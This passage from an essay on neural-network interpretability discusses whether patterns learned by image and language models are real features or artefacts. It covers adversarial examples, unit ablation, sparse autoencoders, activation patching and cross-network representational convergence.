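By this standard, the hills in open_nsfw are more like the snow, at least if Goh was right that they came from Yahoo's safe pictures. They would then be an artefact of the data collection, not of the network's processing. The neuron s might track scenery quite accurately, but Yahoo's users wanted to know whether a picture was pornographic.

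### What birds see and what directors want

Buckner warns against treating a pattern as an artefact just because people can't see it. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cells, while most people have three, so a patch of feathers that looks dull to a person may look striking to a bird choosing a mate. The bird is responding to a real difference in the feathers, and the fragile patterns might be real in the same way.

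Boge thinks adversarial examples are weak grounds for crediting networks with alien concepts. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because he was wearing a little make-up, we wouldn't say that the officer had alien concepts. But this comparison assumes that the change is small for the network as well as for us. A varnish that blocked ultraviolet light might ruin a bird's display without any person noticing, and the other birds wouldn't be incompetent for failing to respond to it.

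The fragile patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Buckner treats "non-robust" as more or less equivalent to "incomprehensible to humans", but Ilyas and colleagues define the term only by whether a small change can reverse the feature. People can see whiskers, but they don't normally decide that something is a cat from its whiskers alone.

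Another difficulty is that what counts as an artefact seems to depend on what people want. One fan counted 721 lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film. Abrams wanted them because he thought the future should look too bright for the screen to contain. If an artefact is an unwanted pattern, his flares weren't artefacts. Similarly, an engineer who only needs the timing of someone's heartbeats may welcome the Gibbs overshoot because it makes the jumps easy to find. But an engineer who uses voltages from the same curve to set a pacemaker could make a dangerous mistake.

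Where a pattern comes from is a separate question from whether anyone wants it. Abrams's lens flares came from lenses, and perhaps in a few cases from a computer, whatever he meant by them. However, depending on the observer's equipment isn't enough to make a pattern an artefact, because every colour would then be one. The same light can look blue or gold depending on what lighting the viewer unconsciously assumes, as people discovered when they argued online about a photograph of a dress.

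A better approach is to look at what someone infers from the pattern. A viewer can correctly use lens flare to locate the sun, but would be wrong to think the flare was a ray gun.

Even this is hard to apply to many adversarial examples. The golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel was not a photograph, so there was no object for the label to get right or wrong. Buckner (2021) went further and suggested that networks' labels for adversarial examples may be correct.

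### Grue

Predictive success can't settle which categories are natural, in the sense that we can rely on them in new cases. Nelson Goodman's word "grue", for example, applies to things first examined before a certain date, say 2050, if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but if the second is true, an emerald first examined in 2051 will be blue.

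Goodman argued that "grue" is not a bad category just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that people are used to it.

W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped our senses to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust them. Buckner points out that this defends the categories we have without showing that others would fail. Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually discard our everyday sense of similarity, and networks might offer science a different place to start. Buckner's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Other researchers had suggested that networks might do this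 using "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein, and Buckner speculates that these resemble the fragile patterns in photographs. The fingerprints might be real properties of proteins that people can't grasp, or they might be artefacts.

Grue also explains why a high test score is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers usually take the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, so a good score is like a correct prediction about emeralds before 2050. A wolf detector and a snow detector could both get a perfect score. Summer photographs would distinguish them, but some other pair of categories would always fit all the evidence so far. This is also true of every human category, so grue gives us no special reason to distrust a network's categories.

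### Can an artefact represent something?

An artefact can become useful once somebody understands it. When a train passes, the pitch of its horn seems to drop, although the horn hasn't changed. This Doppler effect can mislead an inexperienced listener, but weather forecasters use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

Something similar could happen inside a network without anyone understanding it. Suppose the early layers produced a ripple beside every sharp edge, like the Gibbs overshoot, and training then led a later layer to use the ripple to find edges. Because the ripple would carry information about edges that the network exploits, it could satisfy Yetman's conditions for representation even though it began as a by-product. A layer that used the ripple to measure brightness would still get the wrong answer.

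Boge uses artefacts to argue against meaning in networks. He discusses an experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. When they switched off units associated with trees, fewer trees appeared. Other units produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that people don't connect beds with violet smudges, and that if the smudges are as meaningful as the beds to a network that draws bedrooms, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it. He thinks the network has only learned which patterns of pixels go together.

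The argument is stronger against human-like concepts than against representation in general. Buckner's migraine auras didn't stop him from seeing the trees. A representationalist can say that the units for beds represent beds and the units for smudges represent nothing, or at least nothing useful. Boge could reply that Buckner knew the aura wasn't part of the forest, whereas nothing suggests that the network could tell a smudge from a bedroom ornament. That difference is real, but it concerns what the network can do with its representations rather than whether it has any.

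A state might also be a representation for the network but be useless to a scientist. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that the network is the user of its learned representations, while a scientific representation has to let people draw justified conclusions about the world. Discovering that a network uses information about some property explains the network's behaviour, but may not help anyone reason about what the network was trained on.

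### Finding out

Buckner proposes three ways to identify artefacts. The first, which worked for checkerboard artefacts, is to sort the fragile patterns into types, as Goh began to do with his ensembles and containments, and find out which choices in building a network cause each type.

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis attempted something like this for adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They blame superposition. Because the features in a crowded network overlap, activating one slightly activates others. Normally this does little harm, because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.2, the target rises by

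50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1

which might be enough to make it look fully present. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a similar explanation and notes how common the crowding is. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has to distinguish 1,000 labels using only 512 numbers.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. The networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks made them pack in fewer. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control the packing in ResNet-18, so they estimated it from how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the network's activity. The reconstructions were better for versions trained to resist attacks, which suggests that their features overlapped less. Gorton and Lewis conclude that overlap is one cause of adversarial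 examples, though not necessarily the only one.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from wrongly labelled pictures because the alterations to those pictures contain overlapping combinations of useful features. If they are right, many fragile patterns are artefacts of how networks store information but still contain useful features.

Buckner next proposes checking patterns across methods. Sociologists often can't fully trust any single survey method, so they ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Researchers could likewise train different kinds of network on the same data and see which patterns recur. Li and colleagues did much the same with four ways of training, counting a feature as truly useful only if it worked under all of them. The fragile patterns did badly, but the supposedly robust ones also lost most of their robustness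 under other kinds of training, so the test didn't neatly separate real features from artefacts.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. Cameras with similar lenses may all produce flares, and cameras with three colour sensors may all miss colours that birds see. Buckner recognises that researchers won't know which parts of a network to vary until they know which choices cause which patterns, so checking for agreement depends on finding those causes.

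Background knowledge can help researchers tell structure from statistical artefacts. Andrews warns that scientists who try to use machine learning without theory mistake one for the other. Kieval recommends building knowledge of the subject into the network's design, which gives some reason to think that what the network learns reflects the subject, though later evidence could overturn that conclusion.

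Buckner's last test is intervention. If a pattern is a real feature of something, changing the pattern should change other things about it. Taking migraine medicine might have prevented Buckner's aura, but it wouldn't have changed the forest. But if biologists could use a network's interaction fingerprints to make a protein fold into a chosen shape, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprints weren't artefacts.

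Passing this test is stronger evidence that a pattern is real than failing it is evidence that the pattern is an artefact. Buckner thinks the test may be too strict for sciences that can't easily intervene on what they study, and he later dropped it from his list. He suggested instead weighing other merits of an explanation, such as its precision and its fit with established theory, against people's inability to grasp it. A real pattern can also fail the test if one asks about the wrong effect. For example, the snow under a husky is real even though adding it doesn't turn the husky into a wolf.

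Buckner's interventions change the world rather than the network. Flattening a hill wouldn't change whether the people in front of it are clothed, so scenery isn't what makes a picture safe, even if open_nsfw relies on it. To find out whether open_nsfw does rely on scenery, researchers have to intervene on the network.

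## Interventions that test whether the network uses a category

A neuron's activation may carry information about a network's behaviour without causing it, just as a barometer's needle carries information about the weather. Pushing the needle from "rain" to "fair" doesn't change the weather. In an intervention, researchers change the activation, leave the rest of the network alone and observe what the network does. Switching the neuron off shows whether the behaviour depends on it, and switching it on or strengthening its activation shows whether it can produce the behaviour.

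In a network that generates pictures, finding information about an object in a layer is weak evidence that the network uses a category for that object. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that each layer passes on everything the later layers need to draw the picture. If the picture will contain a tree, that information must already be there in some form. In the experiment that Boge discussed, Bau and colleagues tested whether particular neurons caused the tree to appear.

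### Trees and doors

They studied generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network, which learns to tell those pictures from photographs. Training improves the two networks in turn. The photographs may all show churches, for example, but nobody labels the other things in them.

Each neuron, or unit, in the generator has a separate activation for every part of the picture. Bau and colleagues looked for units that were most active where an image-labelling program found trees. Because a unit can match the trees without causing them, they also forced sets of units to zero (off) or to a fixed value (on) and measured

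effect = average amount of tree with the units on − average amount with the units off

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area, and the network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 door units added doors in reasonable places, such as where there had been a window, but not on a tree or in the sky. The same activation produced different doors in different places.

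López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, takes such results to show that networks find visual categories without human help. The same network design learns a category for beds from pictures of bedrooms and one for trees from pictures of parks, so the design can't contain the categories in advance. He concludes that many visual categories are natural, meaning that they exist in the pictures and don't depend on what people know or say about them. He also thinks the placement of the doors shows that a network's category for an object includes the surroundings where the object belongs.

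Although nobody told the generator about doors, its training pictures already reflect human habits, because people built the churches and chose where to point the cameras. The method also labels units from a fixed list of names, which is the weakness Räz described. The empty skies may have a more ordinary explanation too. Door units were presumably never active in the middle of the sky during training, so the later layers would not have learned to draw a door there.

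A tree unit in an image generator becomes active before there is a picture, so it is more like an instruction to draw a tree than a tree detector. This makes it hard to say how the unit could be wrong. If the door units are on but no door appears in the sky, the instruction wasn't carried out, but that doesn't make it false.

### Ski resorts without snow

In a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, Bau and colleagues found a unit that had learned to detect airplanes. The classifier's labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Using only that unit's activation, they could tell airplanes from other objects in a different collection of photographs with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

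To see which units the classifier relied on, they switched off the 512 units of one late layer one at a time. The four whose loss did most damage to the recognition of ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Larger removals gave these results:

| Units switched off | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming all 365 kinds of scene |
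|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing, for comparison | 50% | 0.27% |

The right-hand column is an important control. It shows that setting 20 units to zero did little general damage, since the network still recognised other scenes almost as well as before. Bau and colleagues also ranked the units on one set of pictures and measured the damage on another, so the result isn't circular.

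Freiesleben thinks better of the work on GANs than of the claim that single units in classifiers represent concepts. Researchers matched a unit with a concept if the two overlapped by as little as 4 per cent, and even the best examples he found overlapped by only 30 per cent. In one network, up to 37 units counted as airplane units. An earlier removal experiment reduced accuracy for the affected class by only about 8 per cent on average. He expects removing all 37 airplane units to do little harm, which would be evidence that they don't represent airplanes.

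The overlap figures are less damning than they look, because the measure in the 2020 article counts only the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations. Even a perfect detector of something that fills a tenth of the picture area couldn't overlap with it by more than 10 per cent. Removing units is a fairer test. The results support Freiesleben about single units, but they also show that a small group of units can be essential. His guess about the airplane units may still be right, because Bau and colleagues chose their 20 units by how much damage removing them did, not by their labels.

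However, removing a unit may do little damage even if the network normally uses it. López-Rubio notes that several units usually learn slightly different versions of the same category, so the others may make up for the loss of one.

### More features than neurons

If a network stores its features in superposition, single neurons may be the wrong thing to switch off, because the features share them. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to distinguish hills, trucks and umbrellas. It could use these activations:

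| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hills | 1 | 0 |
| Trucks | 0 | 1 |
| Umbrellas | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1 now responds to two unrelated features, hills and umbrellas. Offert's umbrella neuron may be a case of this. The two neurons' combined activation patterns still distinguish the three features when only one feature is present, but hills and trucks together would look like a very strong umbrella.

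Switching off neuron 1 would be a poor test of whether the network uses hills, because it would also disturb the umbrellas. It is better to change a direction, which is a fixed combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is one tool for finding such directions. It turns a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of numbers, a, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the two steps are

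a = max(0, Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Va + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following as small as possible:

(distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in a)

The number λ sets how strongly training penalises using many parts. In the example above, activations of 0.7 and 0.7 could mean 0.7 of a hill plus 0.7 of a truck, or one umbrella. Both rebuild x perfectly, but the hill and truck add up to 1.4 and the umbrella only to 1, so training favours the umbrella. Using this penalty means assuming that pictures usually contain few parts. If the picture did contain a faint hill and a faint truck, the autoencoder would still produce an umbrella.

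Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested whether directions are easier to interpret than neurons. They grouped the activations of one layer of an image classifier into 256 clusters, as many as the layer has neurons, and took one direction from each cluster. The five pictures that activated a direction most were usually more alike than the five that activated a neuron most. A program measured this similarity, and its scores agreed only moderately well with people's judgments. The cluster directions also did better than those from a sparse autoencoder, so autoencoders aren't always the best way to find directions.

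None of this shows that the network uses the directions. Sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in networks with random weights, so these features need the same intervention tests as neurons.

### Adding a direction

Once researchers have a direction v, they can add some of it to the activations while the network is running:

new activations = old activations + amount × v

This is called steering, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses as a possible way to make AI systems safer.

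Freiesleben describes a related method by Kim and colleagues that starts from a human concept. They recorded a layer's activations for pictures with and without the concept, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept's direction is perpendicular to this boundary. If shifting the activations slightly in that direction changes the classifier's answers, the concept influences them. Kim and colleagues found that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

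The examples may have more in common than the researcher intended. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may stand for orange, and adding it will affect the answers whether it stands for orange or for basketballs. A large enough push in almost any direction will also change something, so a fair test would compare the result with equally large pushes in random directions.

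Researchers can also avoid unnatural values by taking them from a different input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains this method, called activation patching. The researcher runs a language model on one sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activations of one component, and puts them into the same component while the model processes another sentence, such as "The Colosseum is in". If the model then continues with "Paris", the component seems to carry information about the city.

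The researcher can also transfer only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. Call the stored activations A, the original ones B, and the direction v, with a length of 1. Then

patched activations = B + ((A − B) · v) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns of an illusion here, because the patch can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In an invented case, the component has two numbers, p and q. The value of p is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but no later layer uses p. Later layers do respond to q, but q is 0 for both sentences, because the model normally gets the city from somewhere else. Now let v point halfway between p and q:

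A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), v = (0.71, 0.71)

(A − B) · v = 1.41

patched activations = (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The patch has raised q to 1, although q was 0 for both sentences, and the answer may change to Paris. The direction v passes both obvious tests, because it carries information about the city and changing it changes the answer. But the model never uses that information. Replacing the whole component would have shown this, because q would have stayed at 0 and the answer would not have changed.

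A patch can have a genuine effect even if its direction mixes a number the model uses with one it doesn't. If A had been (1, 1) and B (−1, −1), the same patch would have turned B into exactly A, and the effect would have been genuine. Whether the effect is genuine depends on whether q varies in ordinary use, which researchers can check by recording q for ordinary sentences.

### Categories without a name

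Researchers can switch off a unit and measure how much performance drops without knowing what the unit responds to. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, units that mattered to many kinds of scene tended to match named concepts better than units that mattered to one kind or none. The units without good names therefore seem to have contributed less across scenes, though some may have been essential to a single kind.

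Zhang and colleagues looked for unfamiliar categories in Gemma-2-2B, a language model. They recorded which words and word fragments activated each part of 36 sparse autoencoders. For each letter, they found the smallest part active for most of the words starting with it. Only 5 per cent of these parts roughly matched the letter. The part for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to mean something like "b near the start". Even that isn't quite right, because a description that scored 0.93 out of 1 on a sample of new words scored only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

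They then tested whether the overlap between two parts could define a new category. They chose 120 pairs that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, they gave the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 some words that activated both parts and some that didn't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate test, the model had to pick out new words using only the rule. The rule worked well for 37 pairs.

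A language model also classified how each of these 37 overlaps related to its two parts. It labeled 14 as the obvious common meaning of the two parts and 16 as only a portion of that meaning. It labeled the other seven as novel because it identified nothing in common between the two parts, even though their overlap was a clear category. One novel overlap, between a part for forms of "add" and a part for verbs of arranging and sorting, contained verbs meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete. Another contained chemical elements, metals and minerals.

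This is weak evidence that the model forms new concepts. The label "novel" depends on a language model not finding a connection, and adding and sorting are both things people do to lists. Zhang and colleagues found that the language model's judgements about what two parts share didn't predict how well the rules worked, and say such judgements need to be checked on new data. The sample test also favours broad rules, as it did for "b".

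Moreover, the method counted an overlap only if a short rule described it, so it could hardly have found a category that people can't express. Any such category would be among the other 83 pairs, along with the meaningless pairs. The language model couldn't describe a pattern in six pairs, although some of these were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict. Nobody intervened on the overlaps, so it isn't known whether Gemma uses any of them.

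Zhang and colleagues also argue that whether a neuron seems to have several meanings depends on human vocabulary. "Hills or umbrellas" sounds like two categories partly because English has no single word for both. An intervention could help show whether the network has one category or two. If the later layers always respond to hills and umbrellas in the same way, the network has one odd category. If they use other neurons to tell the two apart, it has two ordinary categories that share a neuron.

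### Neurons for what is missing

"Safe for work" describes what a picture doesn't contain. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied how a network can learn such a category. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the neuron's activation. A simple version needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and a positive connection from something else to keep the neuron active when the concept is missing:

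activation = (weight × something else) − (weight × the missing thing)

Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. Both kinds of picture also contained between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours, which gave no clue to the answer. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive connection from red and blue and a negative one from green. When they looked for what activated this output most, they found only red and blue. They found green only when they looked for what activated it least.

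Like the red and blue pixels, the hills in Goh's pictures may be prominent without being what the neuron s in open_nsfw represents. The neuron might mainly respond to the absence of nudity, while scenery helps keep it active. The hills might still be useful evidence that a photograph is safe, which the pixels are not, if Yahoo's safe photographs contained more scenery than its unsafe ones.

Hesse and colleagues found signs of the same arrangement in full-sized image classifiers. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In one classifier, VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the unit very little. Some of that drop is expected from how they chose the patches, but covering a corner isn't enough to cause it, since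 random patches lowered the average much less.

An older method had described some units as responding to "not" something because their active regions didn't overlap with it. But adding that thing to the pictures lowered the activation no more than adding a random patch did (2.51 against 2.53), so the correlation was again misleading.

An experiment with pictures of skin growths shows that the absence of a feature can affect a network's diagnosis. All the harmless growths in the training pictures had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. Hesse and colleagues trained a network not to treat the patch as a sign of harmlessness. It then recognised 88 per cent of cancers without a patch but only 17 per cent of cancers with one, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When they discouraged that as well, it recognised 43 per cent of cancers with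 a patch.

These experiments changed the pictures or the training, not the activations inside a finished network. Anyone could run similar tests on open_nsfw. One could paste nudity into a real landscape and see whether s falls, or switch off units in earlier layers that respond to cliffs or water and see whether s falls for ordinary holiday photographs.

Suppose these interventions worked and showed that scenery raises s and nudity lowers it. A photograph of an office, with no scenery and no nudity, might then leave s low. That low value would be a mistake if s stands for "safe", but not if it stands for "scenery without nudity". Every intervention on the network would have the same result under either reading, so interventions would not settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander.

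## Comparisons between separately trained networks

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and the same training photographs end up with different weights. If both still respond to hills, that response is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the comparison rules out only causes that differ between the networks. Anything they share, such as the design or the photographs, could have produced the same artefact in both.

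An invented example shows how far repetition helps. Suppose an accidental category has a 10 per cent chance of turning up in any one training run, while a category that the photographs favour has a 90 per cent chance. The chances of finding it in all of five runs are

accident: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

favoured by the photographs: 0.9⁵ = 0.59

Five runs all but rule out an accident. But the photographs might favour hills because safe pictures everywhere contain more scenery, or because someone at Yahoo collected a lot of holiday snaps, and the result is 0.59 either way. More runs wouldn't help. Researchers have to change something besides the random start:

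| What differs between the networks | What a shared category is unlikely to be | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | An accident of one run | The photographs or the design |
| Design as well | A quirk of one design | The photographs |
| Photographs as well | A quirk of one collection | Habits that most photographers share |
| Kind of input, such as pictures and text | A quirk of photography | Human interests, which shape both photographs and captions |

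Buckner advises checking patterns across methods. One could do this for open_nsfw by repeating Goh's search on pornography filters that other companies trained on their own pictures.

### How to measure similarity

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron doesn't work, because the twelfth neuron in one doesn't necessarily correspond to the twelfth in the other. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network places close together.

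Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For every input, they list the k closest inputs in each network's latent space, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average over all inputs. In this invented example k is 2, and each latent space has only one dimension, so a single number gives a picture's position:

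| Picture | Position in A | Position in B | Closest two in A | Closest two in B | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brook | 0 | 0 | Hill, beach | Hill, beach | 2 |
| Hill | 1 | 1 | Brook, beach | Brook, beach | 2 |
| Beach | 3 | 4 | Hill, brook | Bedroom, hill | 1 |
| Bedroom | 10 | 6 | Kitchen, office | Beach, kitchen | 1 |
| Kitchen | 12 | 9 | Office, bedroom | Office, bedroom | 2 |
| Office | 13 | 10 | Kitchen, bedroom | Kitchen, bedroom | 2 |

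Network B places the beach near the bedroom, perhaps because people undress in both. The lists share 10 of 12 entries, so the score is 0.83. Unrelated networks would score 0.4 on average, because a random list contains two of the other five pictures. With n inputs and k entries per list, the chance level is k / (n − 1).

The measure depends only on the order of the neighbours, so it makes no difference that the distance between beach and bedroom is 7 in network A and 2 in network B. A stricter measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities of all pairs of inputs. Huh and colleagues thought this too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a network's representations.

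### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data for different purposes. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks on photographs of places, grouping the networks by their performance on a range of other visual tasks. The most capable networks were the most alike. They also cite an experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a small learned adaptor to join the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet to the later layers of one trained on places. The combined network still worked well.

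Huh and colleagues then compared image networks with language models by giving the image networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models were more similar to the image networks, but the highest score was 0.16. With about a thousand pairs and lists of ten neighbours, this score means that two lists shared 1.6 entries on average, compared with 0.1 entries expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

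They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to favour simple ones. For an idealised world, they also show what certain networks would converge on. These networks learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations that don't. Up to a constant, the similarity they learn for two things a and b is

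ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If hills appear in 10 per cent of observations, brooks in 10 per cent, and both in 5 per cent, the similarity is ln(0.05 / (0.10 × 0.10)), or about 1.6. The formula depends only on these frequencies, not on pixels or words, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on captions would learn the same similarities.

This works only if every event has its own photograph and its own caption, and neither leaves out any information about the event. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the image networks.

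The argument in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also applies mainly to networks that do many things. According to the paper, a system built for one purpose may take shortcuts, so the hypothesis gives little reason to think that the hills of open_nsfw would appear in other networks. The paper also suggests an explanation for convergence unrelated to reality, that developers often want human-like systems and build them for the same kinds of computer chip.

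A similarity score for a whole layer doesn't show whether any particular category recurs. Huh and colleagues describe more direct evidence from Dravid and colleagues, who searched several image networks for individual neurons that respond to the same patterns. They found some, which they called Rosetta neurons.

### How much of the similarity is chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can look more alike simply because they are larger. For CKA, the similarity expected by chance rises with the number of neurons in a layer relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers usually also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network give 384 comparisons, so the highest score will be partly luck. Since more capable networks are usually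 wider and deeper, both effects could look like convergence.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they take a cutoff that chance scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and calculate

corrected score = (raw score − cutoff) / (1 − cutoff)

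Anything below the cutoff counts as 0. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the cutoff is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the cutoff is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase with size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

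Researchers still dispute how far separately trained networks converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, even after calibration, agreement between networks about relations between inputs extends beyond close neighbours and generally grows as models become more capable. But it found much weaker convergence when the measure required closer agreement about distances, so exact distances look like the weakest part of the original hypothesis.

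*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a network's activations also depend on the data, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain all of the similarity between them. For example, almost any two competent classifiers would agree on a test set that contained only beaches and offices.

Similar activations may also be weaker evidence of similar reasoning than they seem. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes language models that represent problems similarly but reason about them differently. On hard problems, the models spread their attention over more of the text, which made their activations more alike. The shared activations also contained task-relevant information that the models didn't use.

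### Agreement and content

Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't show what their states stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state that normally responds to dogs also responds to a horse in poor light. This is a mistake only if the state stands for dogs and not for "dog, or horse in poor light". If two networks both group the badly lit horse with dogs, their similarity score goes up, but they may be making the same mistake.

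Landau and Keren think that the results of Gröger and colleagues give this worry practical consequences. But the correction removes similarity that arises by chance, and the two networks that misplace the horse aren't agreeing by chance. Landau and Keren's other recommendation is more useful here. They suggest studying what the later parts of a network do with a state, since on many theories this helps to determine the state's content.

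Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) provides a decision tree for classifying such views. Structural realists hold that structures exist in nature and science discovers them, while structural idealists hold that people impose them for their own purposes. The tree classifies a paper by whether it treats the parts of a network as things in their own right, whether it treats their structure as discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether the structure is empirical or purely mathematical.

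Culcu applied this to five machine-learning papers and classed three as structural idealism and none as structural realism. One reader's classification of five papers is weak evidence about the field, and the sample didn't include Huh and colleagues, who nearly state the realist position outright. Culcu also observes that if networks discover real patterns, different designs should converge. That is reasonable, but convergence wouldn't show that the patterns are real, because networks could also converge by learning the same human habits from the same photographs.

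### Different features from one network

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to check whether a category recurs across networks, but the autoencoders also start from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the activity of a single language model, changing only the random starting weights.

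In "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features", Paulo and Belrose paired each feature of one autoencoder with a different feature of another, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once comparing the weights that detect each feature and once comparing the weights that rebuild the network's activity from it. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and the cosine of the angle between the partners was at least 0.7 in both cases, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30 per cent were shared. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42 per cent were. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

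Shared parts were easier to describe on average, but some unshared parts were also easy to understand. One unshared part responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another autoencoder responded to pieces of longer words, often in foreign languages.

Both autoencoders examined the same model, so the differences must come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses. Similarly, counties and postcode areas are both valid ways to divide a country. When autoencoders find different parts in two networks, the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. To find out, researchers would first have to measure how much two autoencoders differ on one network.

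The amount of overlap also depends on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that more than 90 per cent of the parts were shared, but they used smaller autoencoders of a different type. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that type, and less when they increased the number of parts.

High agreement between autoencoders wouldn't prove that they had found the right features, either. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on artificial data. In the more realistic test, all four recovered mainly the most common features, and the best found only 43 per cent of all the features. Autoencoders that recover mainly common features could agree closely and still miss the same rare ones.

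### What untrained networks have in common

Heap and colleagues' study of language models with random weights raises another problem for comparisons. Two trained networks might share a readable feature that neither learned.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a piece of text contains a few features out of a long list. Write them as a list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and let a fixed table of numbers D turn z into the network's input:

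x = Dz

A layer with random weights W multiplies this input:

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

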